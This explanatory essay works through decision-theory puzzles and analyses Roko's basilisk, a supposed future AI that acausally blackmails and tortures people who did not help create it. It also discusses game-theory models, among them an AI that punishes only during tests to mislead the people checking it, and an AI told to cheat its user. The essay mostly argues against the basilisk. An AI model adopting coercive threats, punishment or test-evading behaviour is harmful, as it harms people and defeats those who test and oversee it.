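Parfit's hitchhiker is a similar problem that is easier to accept. LessWrong writers named it after a case in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A traveler is dying in the desert and has no cash. A selfish driver stops and offers to take her to town if she promises to pay him $100 from a cash machine there. He is very good at reading faces and will leave her behind if he expects her to break her promise.

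Once she reaches town, paying cannot make her rescue any more certain. A CDT agent would therefore keep the $100, and so would an EDT agent, because she already knows she is safe. The driver can tell from her face that she would not pay and leaves her in the desert, even though she would gladly have committed to paying.

Suppose she values her life at $1,000,000 and the driver reads her correctly with probability *a*. The policy of paying is worth *a* × $999,900, because he rescues her if he reads her correctly, and she then pays $100. The policy of refusing is worth (1 − *a*) × $1,000,000, because he rescues her only by mistake. Paying is better if he does even slightly better than chance, so a UDT agent pays. TDT's answer is less clear, because it depends on whether she takes her safe arrival as given before considering what her computation should output.

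The hitchhiker who pays loses $100 but is alive. Someone who pays in the counterfactual mugging loses $100 and gets nothing in return, because she would have been rewarded only if the coin had landed the other way. People can therefore agree that the hitchhiker should pay without agreeing that she should.

### What was unfinished

Neither theory was complete. Yudkowsky put off presenting the TDT algorithm formally because he wanted to add more steps first, and the manuscript ends without a formal presentation. He also had no method for assigning probabilities to unknown results of computations, and suggested asking a human mathematician as a stopgap. To handle good but imperfect predictors, he drew an arrow from the player's computation to the prediction, which he admitted was somewhat ad hoc.

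*Towards a New Decision Theory* assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that estimates what would follow from each possible output. Dai called handling mathematical uncertainty an open problem, along with translating a person's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

The deepest gap concerns *logical counterfactuals*, which are claims about what would be true if a computation had a different result. An ordinary counterfactual describes a possible world, such as one where a coin landed the other way. But there is no possible world where 678 × 987 is 669168, and anyone who assumes there is can prove anything from the contradiction. An agent who runs a fixed program has the same problem with her own choices, since only one output is logically possible. Yudkowsky accepts that she has to imagine impossible worlds in order to decide, which she can do because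 she does not yet know which of them are impossible.

He adds a rule that she should never imagine the same computation giving two different results. This rule is enough for Clara and her twin, but it doesn't settle cases where the systems are only somewhat alike, such as a future AI and Anna's vague idea of it. Nobody had a general method for working out how Anna's idea would have differed if the AI's computation had a different output, and nobody has since found one that most researchers accept.

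In a 2017 paper, Yudkowsky and Soares restated the core of TDT as *functional decision theory* (FDT), in which the agent asks which output of her decision function would have the best results. They too gave no satisfactory definition of logical counterfactuals. A philosopher who refereed the paper for a journal later published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He thought the theory was wrong but had recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper.

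### Promises and threats

The hitchhiker in town and a threatener whose target has just refused are in much the same position. Each can do something that leaves her worse off and that she earlier wanted another person to expect of her, but the act can no longer influence that person. A CDT agent would keep the money in the first case and drop the threat in the second. A UDT agent would pay, and would also carry out the threat if threatening had looked like the best policy from her prior. She only needs the target to understand how she makes decisions, whereas Schelling's man wears explosives to convince an attacker.

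The counterfactual mugging is an even closer comparison. Like the woman who hands Omega $100, an AI that punished Anna after she refused would accept a loss in the actual world for the sake of other worlds in which its policy had persuaded her to help.

Armstrong, who had posted the story of Dave and the boxed AI a month earlier, wrote about blackmail between such agents in March 2010. His post, *The Blackmail Equation*, is his own version of a model that Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop of the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A baron and a countess have had an affair. If the baron reveals it, each of them loses 100. If the countess pays him for his silence, 10 units pass from her to him. The baron has four possible tactics:

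| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she refuses | Her best reply | Result (baron, countess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Silent | Reveals | Pay | 10, −10 |
| Not-a-word | Silent | Silent | Refuse | 0, 0 |
| Anti-blackmail | Reveals | Silent | Refuse | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveals | Reveals | Refuse | −100, −100 |

The baron and the countess each try to predict the other, which could go on forever. To avoid this, the baron assumes for each tactic that she already knows he has adopted it, then works out her best reply. Only blackmail gets him more than 0, so he chooses it, and she pays because losing 10 is better than losing 100.

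Revealing the affair would hurt the baron as much as the countess, but in this model he never has to do it. Armstrong says the baron could just as well threaten to boil himself in tar, if he could commit to it. The size of the threat makes no difference to him only because the countess is certain to pay. If she pays with probability *k*, his expected gain from blackmail is 10*k* − 100(1 − *k*), which is positive only if *k* is above about 91%. If he would lose 10,000 instead of 100 by carrying out the threat, *k* would have to be above about 99.9%.

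Armstrong's version for AIs requires the two agents to exchange source code. The countess must also treat the baron's tactic as fixed, while the baron chooses it by looking at how she would respond. Yudkowsky called the baron's position a *superior epistemic vantage*, which Omega also has over the player in Newcomb's problem. Two agents cannot both have it over each other, because each would have to treat the other's choice as fixed while also choosing based on how the other would respond. But a third person might have it over the baron. Armstrong suggests that the countess's brother could threaten to shoot the baron if he blackmails her.

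In the model, a perfectly rational agent can profit from blackmail if its target reasons like this countess. Yudkowsky objected in a comment on the post that nobody at the workshop had concluded that she had to reason that way. She could refuse to pay no matter what the baron did, and he would then have nothing to gain. He thought the most likely solution was to "respond to offers, not to threats". According to another comment, no existing decision theory reliably did this, and an AI would first need a way to tell offers from threats.

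Other readers argued about timing. One asked why the countess couldn't have committed beforehand to never giving in. A second answered that whoever commits first wins, so her commitment is useless if the baron has already made his. A third thought that "first" meant nothing for agents whose source code had always determined what they would do. This third view fits UDT, under which an agent follows the best policy even if she never thought about blackmail until the letter arrived, but it does not determine which of two such agents would give way.

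The idea of acausal blackmail may have first developed on LessWrong in this discussion, but Armstrong wrote only of "blackmail". The wording closest to the later phrase "acausal blackmail" comes from a reader who had attended the workshop and was still "incredibly confused about acausal/timeless/counterfactual trade/blackmail".

The baron and the countess also know much more about each other than Anna knows about a future AI. The baron can run the countess's program to see how she would respond to each tactic, and the countess can run his to check that he would carry out his threats. A future AI might learn a good deal about Anna from her records, but Anna doesn't have the AI's program to run.

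## July 2010: Roko's argument step by step

On 23 July 2010, four months after Armstrong's story of the baron and the countess, Roko posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick" on LessWrong. Armstrong's baron blackmails for his own profit, but Roko suggested that a benevolent AI, the kind many of his readers hoped to help create, might blackmail those readers.

Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours, but copies survive. RationalWiki, a wiki often critical of LessWrong, kept one, which the anthropologist Beth Singler cites in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018). The wiki's article *Roko's basilisk* also quotes the central passage.

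### The altruist's burden

The title refers to a post that Roko had published the day before, *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*. In it, he argued that markets pay people for producing what others want, so even selfish people end up serving strangers. Charity has no such mechanism. Someone who gives most of her money to an effective cause helps billions of people by a tiny amount each, and they ignore her. Her friends, partner and children lose out, and have good reason to complain. Roko was thinking mainly of donors who wanted to reduce *existential risk*, the danger of a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future. He wrote that his own family and friends had made him suffer for his involvement.

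Some commenters replied that partners resent any time or money spent elsewhere, not just on charity, and that a generous person can look for friends who admire generosity. Others said that giving about 5% of one's income would do some good with little personal sacrifice. Roko accepted this, but said it was still a trade-off between the donor's interests and everyone else's.

The threat in his next post would change that trade-off. If donors expected a future AI to punish them for giving too little, they would have a selfish reason to give.

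### What Roko claimed

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should pursue humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), meaning what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. Roko supposed that somebody builds such an AI. About 150,000 people die every day, and the AI could have saved many of them if it had existed sooner. It therefore has a reason to want people in the past to have funded its development.

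Roko wrote that the AI "may have precommitted to punish" all potential donors who knew about existential risk but gave less than 100% of their disposable income. Donors in 2010 who expected this would give more, making a good outcome more likely. People who had ignored the problem would enjoy a world of plenty that was "a living hell" for many of those who had tried to help, perhaps the less generous half. Roko called this unjust, but thought a utilitarian, who judges acts by their effect on total welfare, would accept this sort of injustice.

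Roko also offered donors a way out. They could buy a lottery ticket and firmly commit to giving any winnings to AI research. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality, so some version of each donor would win and donate a fortune. He thought this would fulfill the donor's side of the bargain with the AI. When a commenter asked whether he was actually doing this, he answered "sure".

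The AI seems to have little reason to accept this. Suppose a $1 ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning $50 million. Averaged over all branches, the ticket raises 50 cents for AI research, so the donor would do more good by donating the dollar. An AI that spared ticket buyers would give up its claim on their whole income for 50 cents, and anyone who predicted this would buy a ticket and give nothing else. The trick makes sense only if one fortune does vastly more for the cause than the same money in small gifts.

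### An objection to building the AI

Roko was criticizing Yudkowsky's plans for AI. He argued that if people build an AI to pursue CEV, it will punish some of its own supporters, and he concluded that nobody should build it. Someone who takes it for granted that the AI is coming might instead conclude that she should pay. People often describe the argument as an appeal to serve the future AI. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, traces this reading to RationalWiki, whose editors thought that Roko was promoting Yudkowsky's plans.

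One commenter said that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to the Singularity Institute than to bring in donations. Roko replied that he sided with the mob. He wanted to replace CEV with a goal that would not let an AI punish people working to reduce existential risk.

Roko could have made a simpler case to show that a utilitarian AI might hurt a few people for the sake of many. He added that the AI might punish people even when the punishment could no longer cause any benefit.

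Roko's idea was not entirely his own. He reported that one person at the Singularity Institute had already been worrying about it. Carl Shulman, a researcher there who had been Roko's roommate in Oxford, later wrote that the post was based on "garbled versions of" some of Shulman's work, which he had discussed with Roko while trying to solve some of its sub-problems. Shulman also described the underlying issue as more general than a failed attempt at a benevolent AI. If he is right, showing that a CEV-based AI would never torture donors answers Roko's argument but not every argument of this type.

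### Eight premises

Roko did not set out his premises as a list, but the argument needs all of these:

1. Such an AI will exist. This is an empirical claim about what people will build and whether it will work as they intended.
2. Earlier help matters to it. This is also empirical. Delay has to be costly, and a donor's money has to reduce the delay. The novelist Charles Stross, whom *Roko's basilisk* quotes, doubted in 2013 that individuals had much influence. If the AI develops from a simpler program that repeatedly improves itself, people alive today are only very indirectly responsible for it.
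3. It reasons timelessly, so that it carries out a policy that looked best before Anna decided, even though she has now decided. Whether it *should* reason this way is a question of decision theory. Whether it *will* is an empirical question.
4. It can identify who knew. This is empirical. Emails and bank records might be enough for someone who is still alive. If she has died, the AI must also be able to recreate her.
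5. Those people can predict its policy. It is an empirical question how much anyone can know about a mind that nobody has built. Decision theory adds a stricter requirement: their prediction must depend on what the AI would really do, as one calculator's display matches another's.
6. They respond to the threat. How people do respond is a matter of psychology, and how they should respond is a matter of decision theory.
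7. Punishing costs it less than it gains. The amounts are empirical, but decision theory determines whether the AI compares them before or after Anna's choice. Afterward, the gain is zero.
8. Its values allow it. This is a claim about ethics, or about what humanity would want on reflection.

An AI might not start out reasoning timelessly, and it is doubtful that it would later choose to do so in the way Roko needs. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a later forum post, includes an objection from the commenter Tailcalled. An AI that follows CDT might rewrite itself to keep its commitments, because people would then trust or fear it from that day on. But rewriting itself could not cause Anna to have donated thirty years earlier, so the AI would have a reason to keep commitments in its future dealings but no reason to punish her. The post replies that the AI's reasoning and a human's prediction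 of it can be linked without any causal path into the past, as in Newcomb's problem. That may persuade an AI that already takes such links into account, but a CDT agent ignores them when it decides whether to rewrite itself. Roko therefore needs an AI that reasons timelessly from the beginning, or one that comes to do so for some other reason.

People might also respond to the threat by working against the AI, as Roko himself wanted to. Suppose that of 100 people who hear of it, ten each give the AI's builders 5 units more than they otherwise would have, and three each do 20 units of damage to the project. The builders gain 50 units and lose 60, so the threat has left them 10 units worse off before the AI has punished anyone.

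When a commenter suggested that even one in a billion was too high a probability for Roko's AI, Roko replied that 10^50 lives were at stake, so even a slight reduction in existential risk could make up for such odds. On that scale, the suffering of a few thousand donors would barely count. But if the threat slightly reduces the chance of a good future, the loss is multiplied by the same number of lives, and if it changes nobody's behavior, the AI gains nothing.

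The AI's benevolence explains why it would be in a hurry to save lives, but an AI that did what people would want on reflection might well refuse to torture anyone. Later versions of the argument avoid this difficulty by leaving out CEV. In *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, the AI's goal is to maximize something that depends on its own existence. Such an AI would have no moral objection to torture. But nobody would have Roko's humanitarian reason for funding it, and its behavior would not be an argument against CEV.

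Eight premises can each be fairly plausible and still be improbable together. If each one has a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all eight are true is 1 in 256. In December 2010, Roko wrote that he regretted ever learning about these ideas and put the probability of harm at something like 1 in 500. Eight premises would give that figure if each were about 46% likely. Even if helping removed all of that risk for Anna, she would have a reason to help only if the punishment were more than 500 times as bad for her as helping.

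### Alice and Bob

The Alignment Forum entry reduces the argument to two agents, Alice and Bob, unrelated to the pair in Nelson's coin toss. Alice lives before Bob, but she knows his source code and is certain that he will exist. She can leave him a large sum of money. Bob might be a program that does things Alice likes if she left him the money, and things she dislikes if she did not.

Suppose the money is worth 10 units to each of them. Bob can hurt Alice by 100 units, which costs him 1.

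If Bob follows CDT, he starts by checking his bank account. If it is empty, hurting Alice would make him 1 worse off without putting any money in the account, so he leaves her alone. If the money is there, he has even less reason to hurt her. Bob would have liked to threaten Alice, but she can work all this out from his source code before he exists, so she has no reason to believe his threats and keeps her money.

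If Bob follows UDT, he asks which policy looks best from before Alice's decision, given that she can read his code:

- If his policy is never to hurt her, she keeps the money and he gets 0.
- If his policy is to hurt her only when the account is empty, she can lose 10 by paying or 100 by refusing. She pays, and he gets 10.

He therefore adopts the second policy. Alice in effect has a copy of his program in her head, so the copy adopts it too, and she learns that his threat is real. If she refused anyway, Bob would see the empty account and still pay 1 unit to hurt her.

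The entry treats TDT and UDT alike here, but the argument is weaker if Bob uses TDT. As with Parfit's hitchhiker, it then depends on whether he takes the empty account he has seen as given.

The entry says only that Bob can "(seemingly)" blackmail Alice. For the blackmail to work, she has to take his program as fixed, as the countess does. If she would refuse no matter what his program contained, his policy of threatening her would get him −1.

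Anna has no source code to read, and she can't be certain that the AI will exist. Alice's decision doesn't affect whether Bob exists, but Roko's AI needs donors. If enough people refuse to donate, the AI may never exist to punish them.

### Whose decision theory matters

The threatener and the target can follow different theories. In this table, each of them follows either CDT or UDT:

| | CDT target | UDT target |
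|---|---|---|
| **CDT threatener** | It will not punish her afterward. If she knows this, she keeps her money. | It will not punish her afterward. If she knows this, she keeps her money. |
| **UDT threatener** | It may punish her. If she believes that it will, she pays to avoid the harm. | It may punish her. She pays, unless her best policy is to refuse such threats. |

Roko's argument therefore needs an AI that reasons timelessly, since neither CDT nor EDT would work. The AI's builders could program a CDT agent to punish people anyway, but then the builders would be the ones making the commitment. A donor who feared the punishment would be responding to an ordinary threat from her contemporaries.

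The threat can work on a target who follows ordinary CDT. If Alice believes that Bob will hurt her for refusing, she expects refusing to cause her harm. She loses 10 by paying and risks losing 100 by refusing, so she should pay if she thinks he is more than 10% likely to carry out the threat. If she follows UDT, she can also consider whether a general policy of refusing would have kept Bob from threatening her at all.

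This contradicts David Auerbach's claim in Slate in July 2014 that the basilisk was dangerous only to people who had accepted the ideas behind it, especially TDT. Anna could think that TDT is nonsense and still have reason to fear an AI that she believes follows it, just as an atheist may have reason to fear a government that punishes blasphemy.

Auerbach's claim may still describe who is likely to worry. Someone who thinks TDT is the correct theory may expect any sufficiently intelligent AI to adopt it, while someone who thinks it is irrational will probably doubt that a superintelligence would follow it, and so will give punishment a very low probability. Auerbach was also right that the AI would have a motive to blackmail only people on whom blackmail worked. But it might work on a person who had never heard of TDT, if someone had convinced her the AI would punish her.

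### Why knowing the argument was supposed to be dangerous

The post became notorious for Roko's further claim that if a donor was thinking of giving more because of the possible punishment, the AI would be "even more likely to want to punish" her. The Alignment Forum entry explains that people who had thought about the argument would have a better chance of simulating the AI's source code in their heads, and so would make better targets.

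A threat has to reach its target, and this one reaches her only if she thinks of it. Suppose, as in Anna's original case, that a person's help is worth 10 to the AI and that punishing someone who refuses costs it 2. The policy of punishing refusal then has different results with different people:

| Person | Chance of helping without the policy | Chance of helping with the policy | Net result for the AI |
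|---|---|---|---|
| Has never heard of existential risk | 0% | 0% | −2.0 |
| Knows about existential risk, but has never imagined the punishment | 5% | 5% | −1.9 |
| Has imagined the punishment and half believes in it | 5% | 25% | +0.5 |
| Has imagined the punishment, but will not give in | 5% | 5% | −1.9 |

The AI gains only from people who half believe in the punishment. By Roko's own logic, then, it has no reason to punish everyone who knew about existential risk, as he suggested it might. A donor who never imagined a punishment could not have given more to avoid it. But once she reads the post, she may start to half believe in the punishment, and the AI then has a reason to threaten her. For this reason, some commenters complained that Roko had endangered them by publishing the post.

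The AI also loses by punishing people who will not give in, so knowing about the argument does not by itself make someone a good target. Those people are safe only if the AI can tell them apart from the half-believers. If it had to treat everyone who had read the post alike, it would still gain from the policy when there were at least four half-believers for each person who would not give in (4 × 0.5 − 1.9 = 0.1). It would then punish stubborn readers too, although the threat could never have worked on them.

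A commenter on the original post compared it to "BLIT", a 1988 story by David Langford in which a picture called a basilisk destroys the mind of anyone who looks at it, whatever they believe. Roko's argument, by contrast, could endanger a reader only if her idea of the AI depended on what the real AI would do. Alice's idea of Bob depends on what Bob would do because she has read his code. Readers of Roko's post learn that he imagined a punishing AI in 2010, which he would have done whether or not the real AI would ever punish anybody.

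## 2010 to 2015: why the future AI would gain nothing by punishing

Most LessWrong readers rejected Roko's argument. They usually objected that once the AI existed, it would gain nothing by torturing Anna, because torture couldn't change what she had already done. Yudkowsky raised further objections, first in an angry comment under Roko's post and then at more length on Reddit in 2014. The Alignment Forum entry on the basilisk reproduces both texts.

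### Anna has already decided

People usually punish someone to reform them, to deter others or to enforce cooperation. As *Roko's basilisk* points out, none of these reasons seems to apply here. Reforming Anna thirty years from now won't get the AI any help today. Governments punish old crimes to deter new ones, but the AI comes into existence only once, and after that nobody can help create it. It might still torture Anna to frighten the people around it into obeying some new order. That would be an ordinary threat against those people, and torturing someone who had helped create the AI would frighten them just as well.

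Yudkowsky called the lack of any gain the "most blatant obstacle" to Roko's argument. For a CDT agent, it settles the matter.

He then conceded that it does not settle the matter for every agent. Many writers, including him, deny that two rational players must defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and he thought that most of their arguments also weaken the reply that punishing gains nothing. The two lines of reasoning have the same form. Clara can take her twin's choice as given and conclude that she will get more by defecting, just as the AI can take Anna's choice as given and conclude that it will save resources by leaving her alone. Anyone who thinks that Clara should cooperate rejects this reasoning, and so cannot use it to show that the AI would leave Anna alone.

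The one difference is that Clara doesn't know what her twin chose, while the AI knows Anna's choice from her bank statements. As in the counterfactual mugging, this knowledge would stop an EDT agent and perhaps a TDT agent from punishing, but not a UDT agent. Roko's defender can therefore answer that a policy of punishing benefits the AI on average. Whether it does depends on how people like Anna form their expectations.

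### What Anna would have to know

In his 2010 comment, Yudkowsky told readers not to think about superintelligent blackmailers in "sufficient detail", because only such detailed thought could give a blackmailer a motive to carry out its threat. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try knew enough to do it, and he wasn't sure that he did either. By 2014 he was more definite, writing that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they tried. In another comment that year, which *Roko's basilisk* quotes, he compared the argument to the Necronomicon, a book of forbidden lore in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. He said a reader would need fairly detailed knowledge of the monster Cthulhu before Cthulhu took any interest in her soul.

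The detail matters because the AI's policy can benefit it only by affecting what Anna expects. Suppose again that her help adds 10 to the AI's utility and that punishing her subtracts 2. She helps with 25% probability if she expects punishment and with 5% probability if she doesn't, and she would certainly expect punishment from an AI that would punish her. The result then depends on how likely she is to expect punishment from an AI that would not punish her.

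| Chance that Anna expects punishment from an AI that would not punish | AI's average result if it punishes refusal | AI's average result if it never punishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (her picture is always right) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% (she imagines a punisher either way) | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The middle column is the same in every row because the AI gains 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 from Anna's help and loses 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 by punishing her refusals. The last column rises because a mistaken Anna gives the AI some help even when it doesn't punish refusals.

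Let *d* be the chance that she expects punishment if the AI would punish, minus the chance that she expects it if the AI would not. It measures how much her expectation depends on the AI's real policy. A policy of punishing increases the AI's average gain from her help by *d* × 0.20 × 10 but loses it 1.5, so the AI gains overall only if *d* is above 75%. In the bottom row *d* is zero, so the AI gets the same 2.5 from her help whether or not it would punish, and any punishment is wasted.

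Anna's case is close to the bottom row of the table. Her picture of the AI comes from forum posts and her own fears, and she would have read the same posts and had the same fears even if the real AI were going to be harmless.

### Believed threats that nobody carries out

Yudkowsky added in 2014 that a blackmailing AI would much prefer to make Anna believe in the punishment without having to punish anyone. In the bottom row, terrifying her and then leaving her alone is worth 2.5 to the AI, while keeping its word is worth only 1.0. He compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, where a player does best by convincing the other that she will cooperate and then defecting. The other player needs very strong knowledge of her to rule that out.

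If Anna understands this, she should expect a bluff, so the bluff won't work on her. The AI would then do better if it could bind itself to punish. But unlike Schelling's man with his explosives, it can't show her that it has done so. She would have to work out from its design that it was committed, and distinguish it from an otherwise identical AI that would let her fear punishment and then do nothing.

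### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have described precisely what could count as enough knowledge. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs in which neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

Suppose Clara and her opponent play their prisoner's dilemma this way, and both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." Both programs cooperate, and each player gets $3. If Clara switched to any other program, her opponent's would defect and she would get $1 at most. The players don't have to follow TDT. Two selfish followers of CDT could do the same, because each player's choice of program causally affects what the other program does. Neither player can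 bluff, since the text that the other program reads is the text that will run.

This arrangement is fragile, because renaming a single variable would make the programs differ and both would defect. *Proof-based cooperation* avoids the problem. Each program searches for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that such proofs exist. It says that if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if provable, the system can prove the statement itself. If "both programs cooperate" were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both programs cooperate. Two programs that search for long enough will therefore both cooperate.

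Blackmail is possible in these games too, but not inevitable. Bob could submit a program that reads Alice's program and hurts her unless it pays him. If she submits one that pays, neither player gains by switching programs. The same is true if her program never pays and his never hurts her.

#### Paying to look inside

Anna's case differs because only one side could read the other in advance, and reading would take effort. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyzes games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate another and learn what the other will do.

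In the main example, a saver with $100,000 considers hiring an AI assistant from a company. If the AI is honest, she and the company split a $50,000 profit. If the company has told it to cheat, the company takes all $150,000. The saver expects to lose her money, so she declines. The company then shares some of the source code, so she can pay a programmer $7,000 to test the AI in a sandbox.

This makes a new equilibrium possible. The saver pays for the test five times out of six and otherwise trusts the AI without testing it, and the company cheats 7% of the time. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. The old equilibrium is still possible too. In it, the company would very probably cheat, and she walks away without testing. With these payoffs, a test that cost more than $20,000 would never be worth buying.

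Kovařík and colleagues prove that if simulation takes too many resources, nobody uses it, and the game is the same as it would be without simulation. If it takes so few that the simulator always uses it, the simulated player can in effect commit to a move in advance, knowing that the simulator will see it and respond. A future AI would need this power over Anna, but it would have it only if she could simulate the AI using few resources, and she can't simulate it at all.

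They also assume that the AI either doesn't know whether it is in a simulation or can't act on that knowledge. A program that could tell the difference might punish people in every test but never in reality, so Anna couldn't learn from testing it whether it would carry out its threat.

#### When looking makes things worse

The saver benefits from being able to look, but another of their examples shows that this ability can hurt the person who has it. She chooses up or down, he chooses left or right, and her payoff comes first:

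| | He plays left | He plays right |
|---|---|---|
| She plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| She plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If she can't see his choice, he should play left, which is better for him whatever she does. She can predict this, so she plays down and gets 2. Now suppose she always sees his choice first and makes her best reply. She plays down if he plays left, which gives him 1, and up if he plays right, which gives him 2. So he plays right, and she gets 1 instead of 2, even though looking didn't itself reduce her payoff.

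Anna would be in a similar position if she could read the AI's program. The AI loses by punishing her as long as she can't, but it might gain from a policy of punishment if she could and always chose whatever was best for her given what she read. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2014. He thought two AIs might go to great lengths to understand each other in order to cooperate, but he saw no reason why a person would do so to give a blackmailer an incentive to follow through.

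The model assumes that the player who reads the program always makes her best reply, so it does not cover someone who would read it and refuse anyway. Later writers examined that policy in detail.

#### What a human reader lacks

If Anna had a draft of the AI's program, she couldn't be sure that the final AI would match it, and she couldn't run a superintelligence in her head. She would need a proof of what the AI would do even after it had read her bank statements, when sparing her would take fewer resources than punishing her.

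She has to predict the AI using her imagination instead of a program. People predict each other partly by using their own minds as models, which works reasonably well because human minds are alike. *Roko's basilisk* compares a human modeling a superintelligence to an ant modeling a human, and suggests that she would end up with a story made out of her own fears. If so, the AI has hardly any influence on what she expects it to do.

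Roko's defender might reply that she doesn't need the program because she might reach the AI's conclusion by a shortcut, as Gauss did with his sum. She could ask whether threatening people like her would benefit the AI. If the AI will ask the same question, their answers may be linked.

This question has no fixed answer for Anna to find. If people like her conclude that the AI will not punish them, they don't help, and the AI gains nothing from a policy of punishment. If they conclude that it will, and their conclusion depends on its policy, the AI may gain from that policy. Either conclusion could be consistent with what the AI then does. Anna also can't check her shortcut, as Gauss could by proving that his gave the right sum. The AI's answer would depend on its goals, how much it values help and what it believed before it looked at the world, and she knows none of these.

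### Building a different AI

So far, the worst outcome for the AI is that Anna ignores it and it wastes its resources. But a policy of punishment could also make people less likely to build it. Yudkowsky wrote that if he had ever expected a particular design to torture people who hadn't helped it, "I would just build a different AI instead".

The people who build an AI have much more influence over whether it exists than a donor does. Suppose 1,000 people like Anna picture the AI accurately, and existing is worth 100,000 to it. The policy of punishing refusal gains the AI an average of 0.5 from each person, or 500 altogether. If the policy also reduces the AI's chance of existing by more than half a percentage point, the AI loses more than it gains. A single lead engineer who discovered the policy and rejected the design could easily reduce that chance by more.

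This counts against Roko's argument because the builders would normally know more about the AI than Anna does. If she knows enough for her expectation to depend on its real policy, they probably know enough to notice the policy and remove it. If they can't tell what the policy is, she probably can't either.

The best answer is that the builders may not control what happens. Suppose any one of ten laboratories could build the punishing AI. If all ten refuse, nobody gets punished. But an engineer who expects another laboratory to give in may fear being punished for refusing and so give in first. The engineers' beliefs about each other could then sustain the threat, but one of them could also end it by building an equally capable AI that didn't torture anybody. Including the torture makes sense only for an engineer who already expects another laboratory to build a torturing AI first.

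Yudkowsky suggested another defense in 2010. A friendly AI could cancel out whatever people had done in response to real blackmail, so that no superintelligence would have a motive to blackmail them. If Anna's savings had advanced the blackmailer's goals by 10 units, the friendly AI would set those goals back by 10. This would work only if somebody built the friendly AI, it had power over something the blackmailer cared about, and it could distinguish real blackmail from imagined blackmail.

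An AI that could influence the past might also do better with rewards. Suppose the AI loses 2 by giving a reward, and the reward raises Anna's chance of helping from 5% to 25%, as the punishment did. The AI gives the reward only if she helps, so its expected loss is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 instead of 1.5. Its builders would also have no reason to scrap the design. The bluffing problem remains, since the AI would rather have her believe in the reward and then not give it. Punishment has one advantage, since the AI may lose very little by making someone extremely unhappy, but this applies only to an AI that doesn't mind making people unhappy.

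### What torture costs a benevolent AI

Roko's AI was supposed to pursue what humanity would want on reflection, known as coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky put the probability that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping it at about zero, and he did not accept that an AI that did so would deserve to be called friendly or even utilitarian. He later said he had always thought the part about CEV was obviously wrong and had been worried about other versions of the idea.

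A strict utilitarian might object that torture is acceptable if it prevents enough suffering elsewhere. Suppose the AI counts Anna's welfare the same as anyone else's, and she would lose 1,000 units of welfare if punished and 50 if she helped. If the punishment policy raises her chance of helping from 5% to 25%, there is a 75% chance that the AI has to torture her, an expected loss of 750 units. Her extra chance of helping adds an expected loss of 0.20 × 50 = 10. The policy is therefore worthwhile only if her help would do other people more than 760 ÷ 0.20 = 3,800 units of good, or 76 times what she loses by helping.

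That figure isn't absurd for money that might prevent a catastrophe, so benevolence alone doesn't rule out the punishment if the AI adds up everyone's welfare and Anna pictures it accurately. But suppose her expectation barely depends on the AI's policy, with *d* equal to 0.1%. The expected suffering is the same, while the extra help is a thousand times less likely. To justify the punishment, her help would have to do about 3.75 million units of good, or 75,000 times what it costs her. A benevolent AI also has a stronger reason to bluff than a selfish one, because bluffing avoids the suffering as well as saving resources.

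*Roko's basilisk* raises a further difficulty for versions in which the AI recreates people who have died. If the AI can bring Anna back to punish her, it can presumably also bring back some of the people who died because it arrived too late. Roko gave those deaths as his reason for urgency. If a recreated Anna really is Anna, then the recreated victims really are those people, and the delay has harmed them much less than he assumed. The AI might lack good enough records to bring everyone back, but a defender of the argument would still need to explain why it would use this ability to torture Anna.

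### If punishing costs almost nothing

The most serious reply to all this is that a superintelligence might be able to punish people for practically nothing. Anna's expectation would then need to depend on its policy only very slightly. With the figures used above, the policy pays when *d* is greater than 0.375 times the cost of punishing her:

| Cost to the AI of punishing Anna | How far her expectation must depend on its policy |
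|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 0.02 | 0.75% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000375%, or about 1 in 2.7 million |

It is hard to be confident that *d* is smaller than one in 2.7 million. Anna's reasoning may be faintly connected to the AI's, and nobody has a theory of logical counterfactuals good enough to show that it isn't.

The calculation assumes that the resources needed for punishment come to matter less to the AI while Anna's help stays just as valuable, and that assumption needs an argument. If the AI controls so much that the resources needed to torture her matter only one millionth as much to it as before, her savings may also matter only one millionth as much, and then *d* has to be above 75% again. Roko could reply that her help still saves lives, but then he has to assume an AI that cares about lives. For that AI, the main reason not to torture Anna is her suffering, which cheaper computers don't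 reduce. The reply works best for an AI that badly wants to have existed sooner and doesn't care who suffers.

Even if punishing used none of the AI's resources, the builders' reaction could still leave it worse off. In the example of 1,000 people like Anna and an AI that values its existence at 100,000, their extra help is worth 1,000 × 0.20 × 10 = 2,000 if all of them expect punishment. Suppose that the same expectation among the builders reduces the AI's chance of existing by 3 percentage points, a loss of 3,000. The AI is then worse off by 1,000 if everybody's expectations depend completely on its policy, and by a thousandth of a unit if they depend on it by one part in a million. It can gain only if the builders' reaction reduces its chance of existing by less than 2 percentage points.

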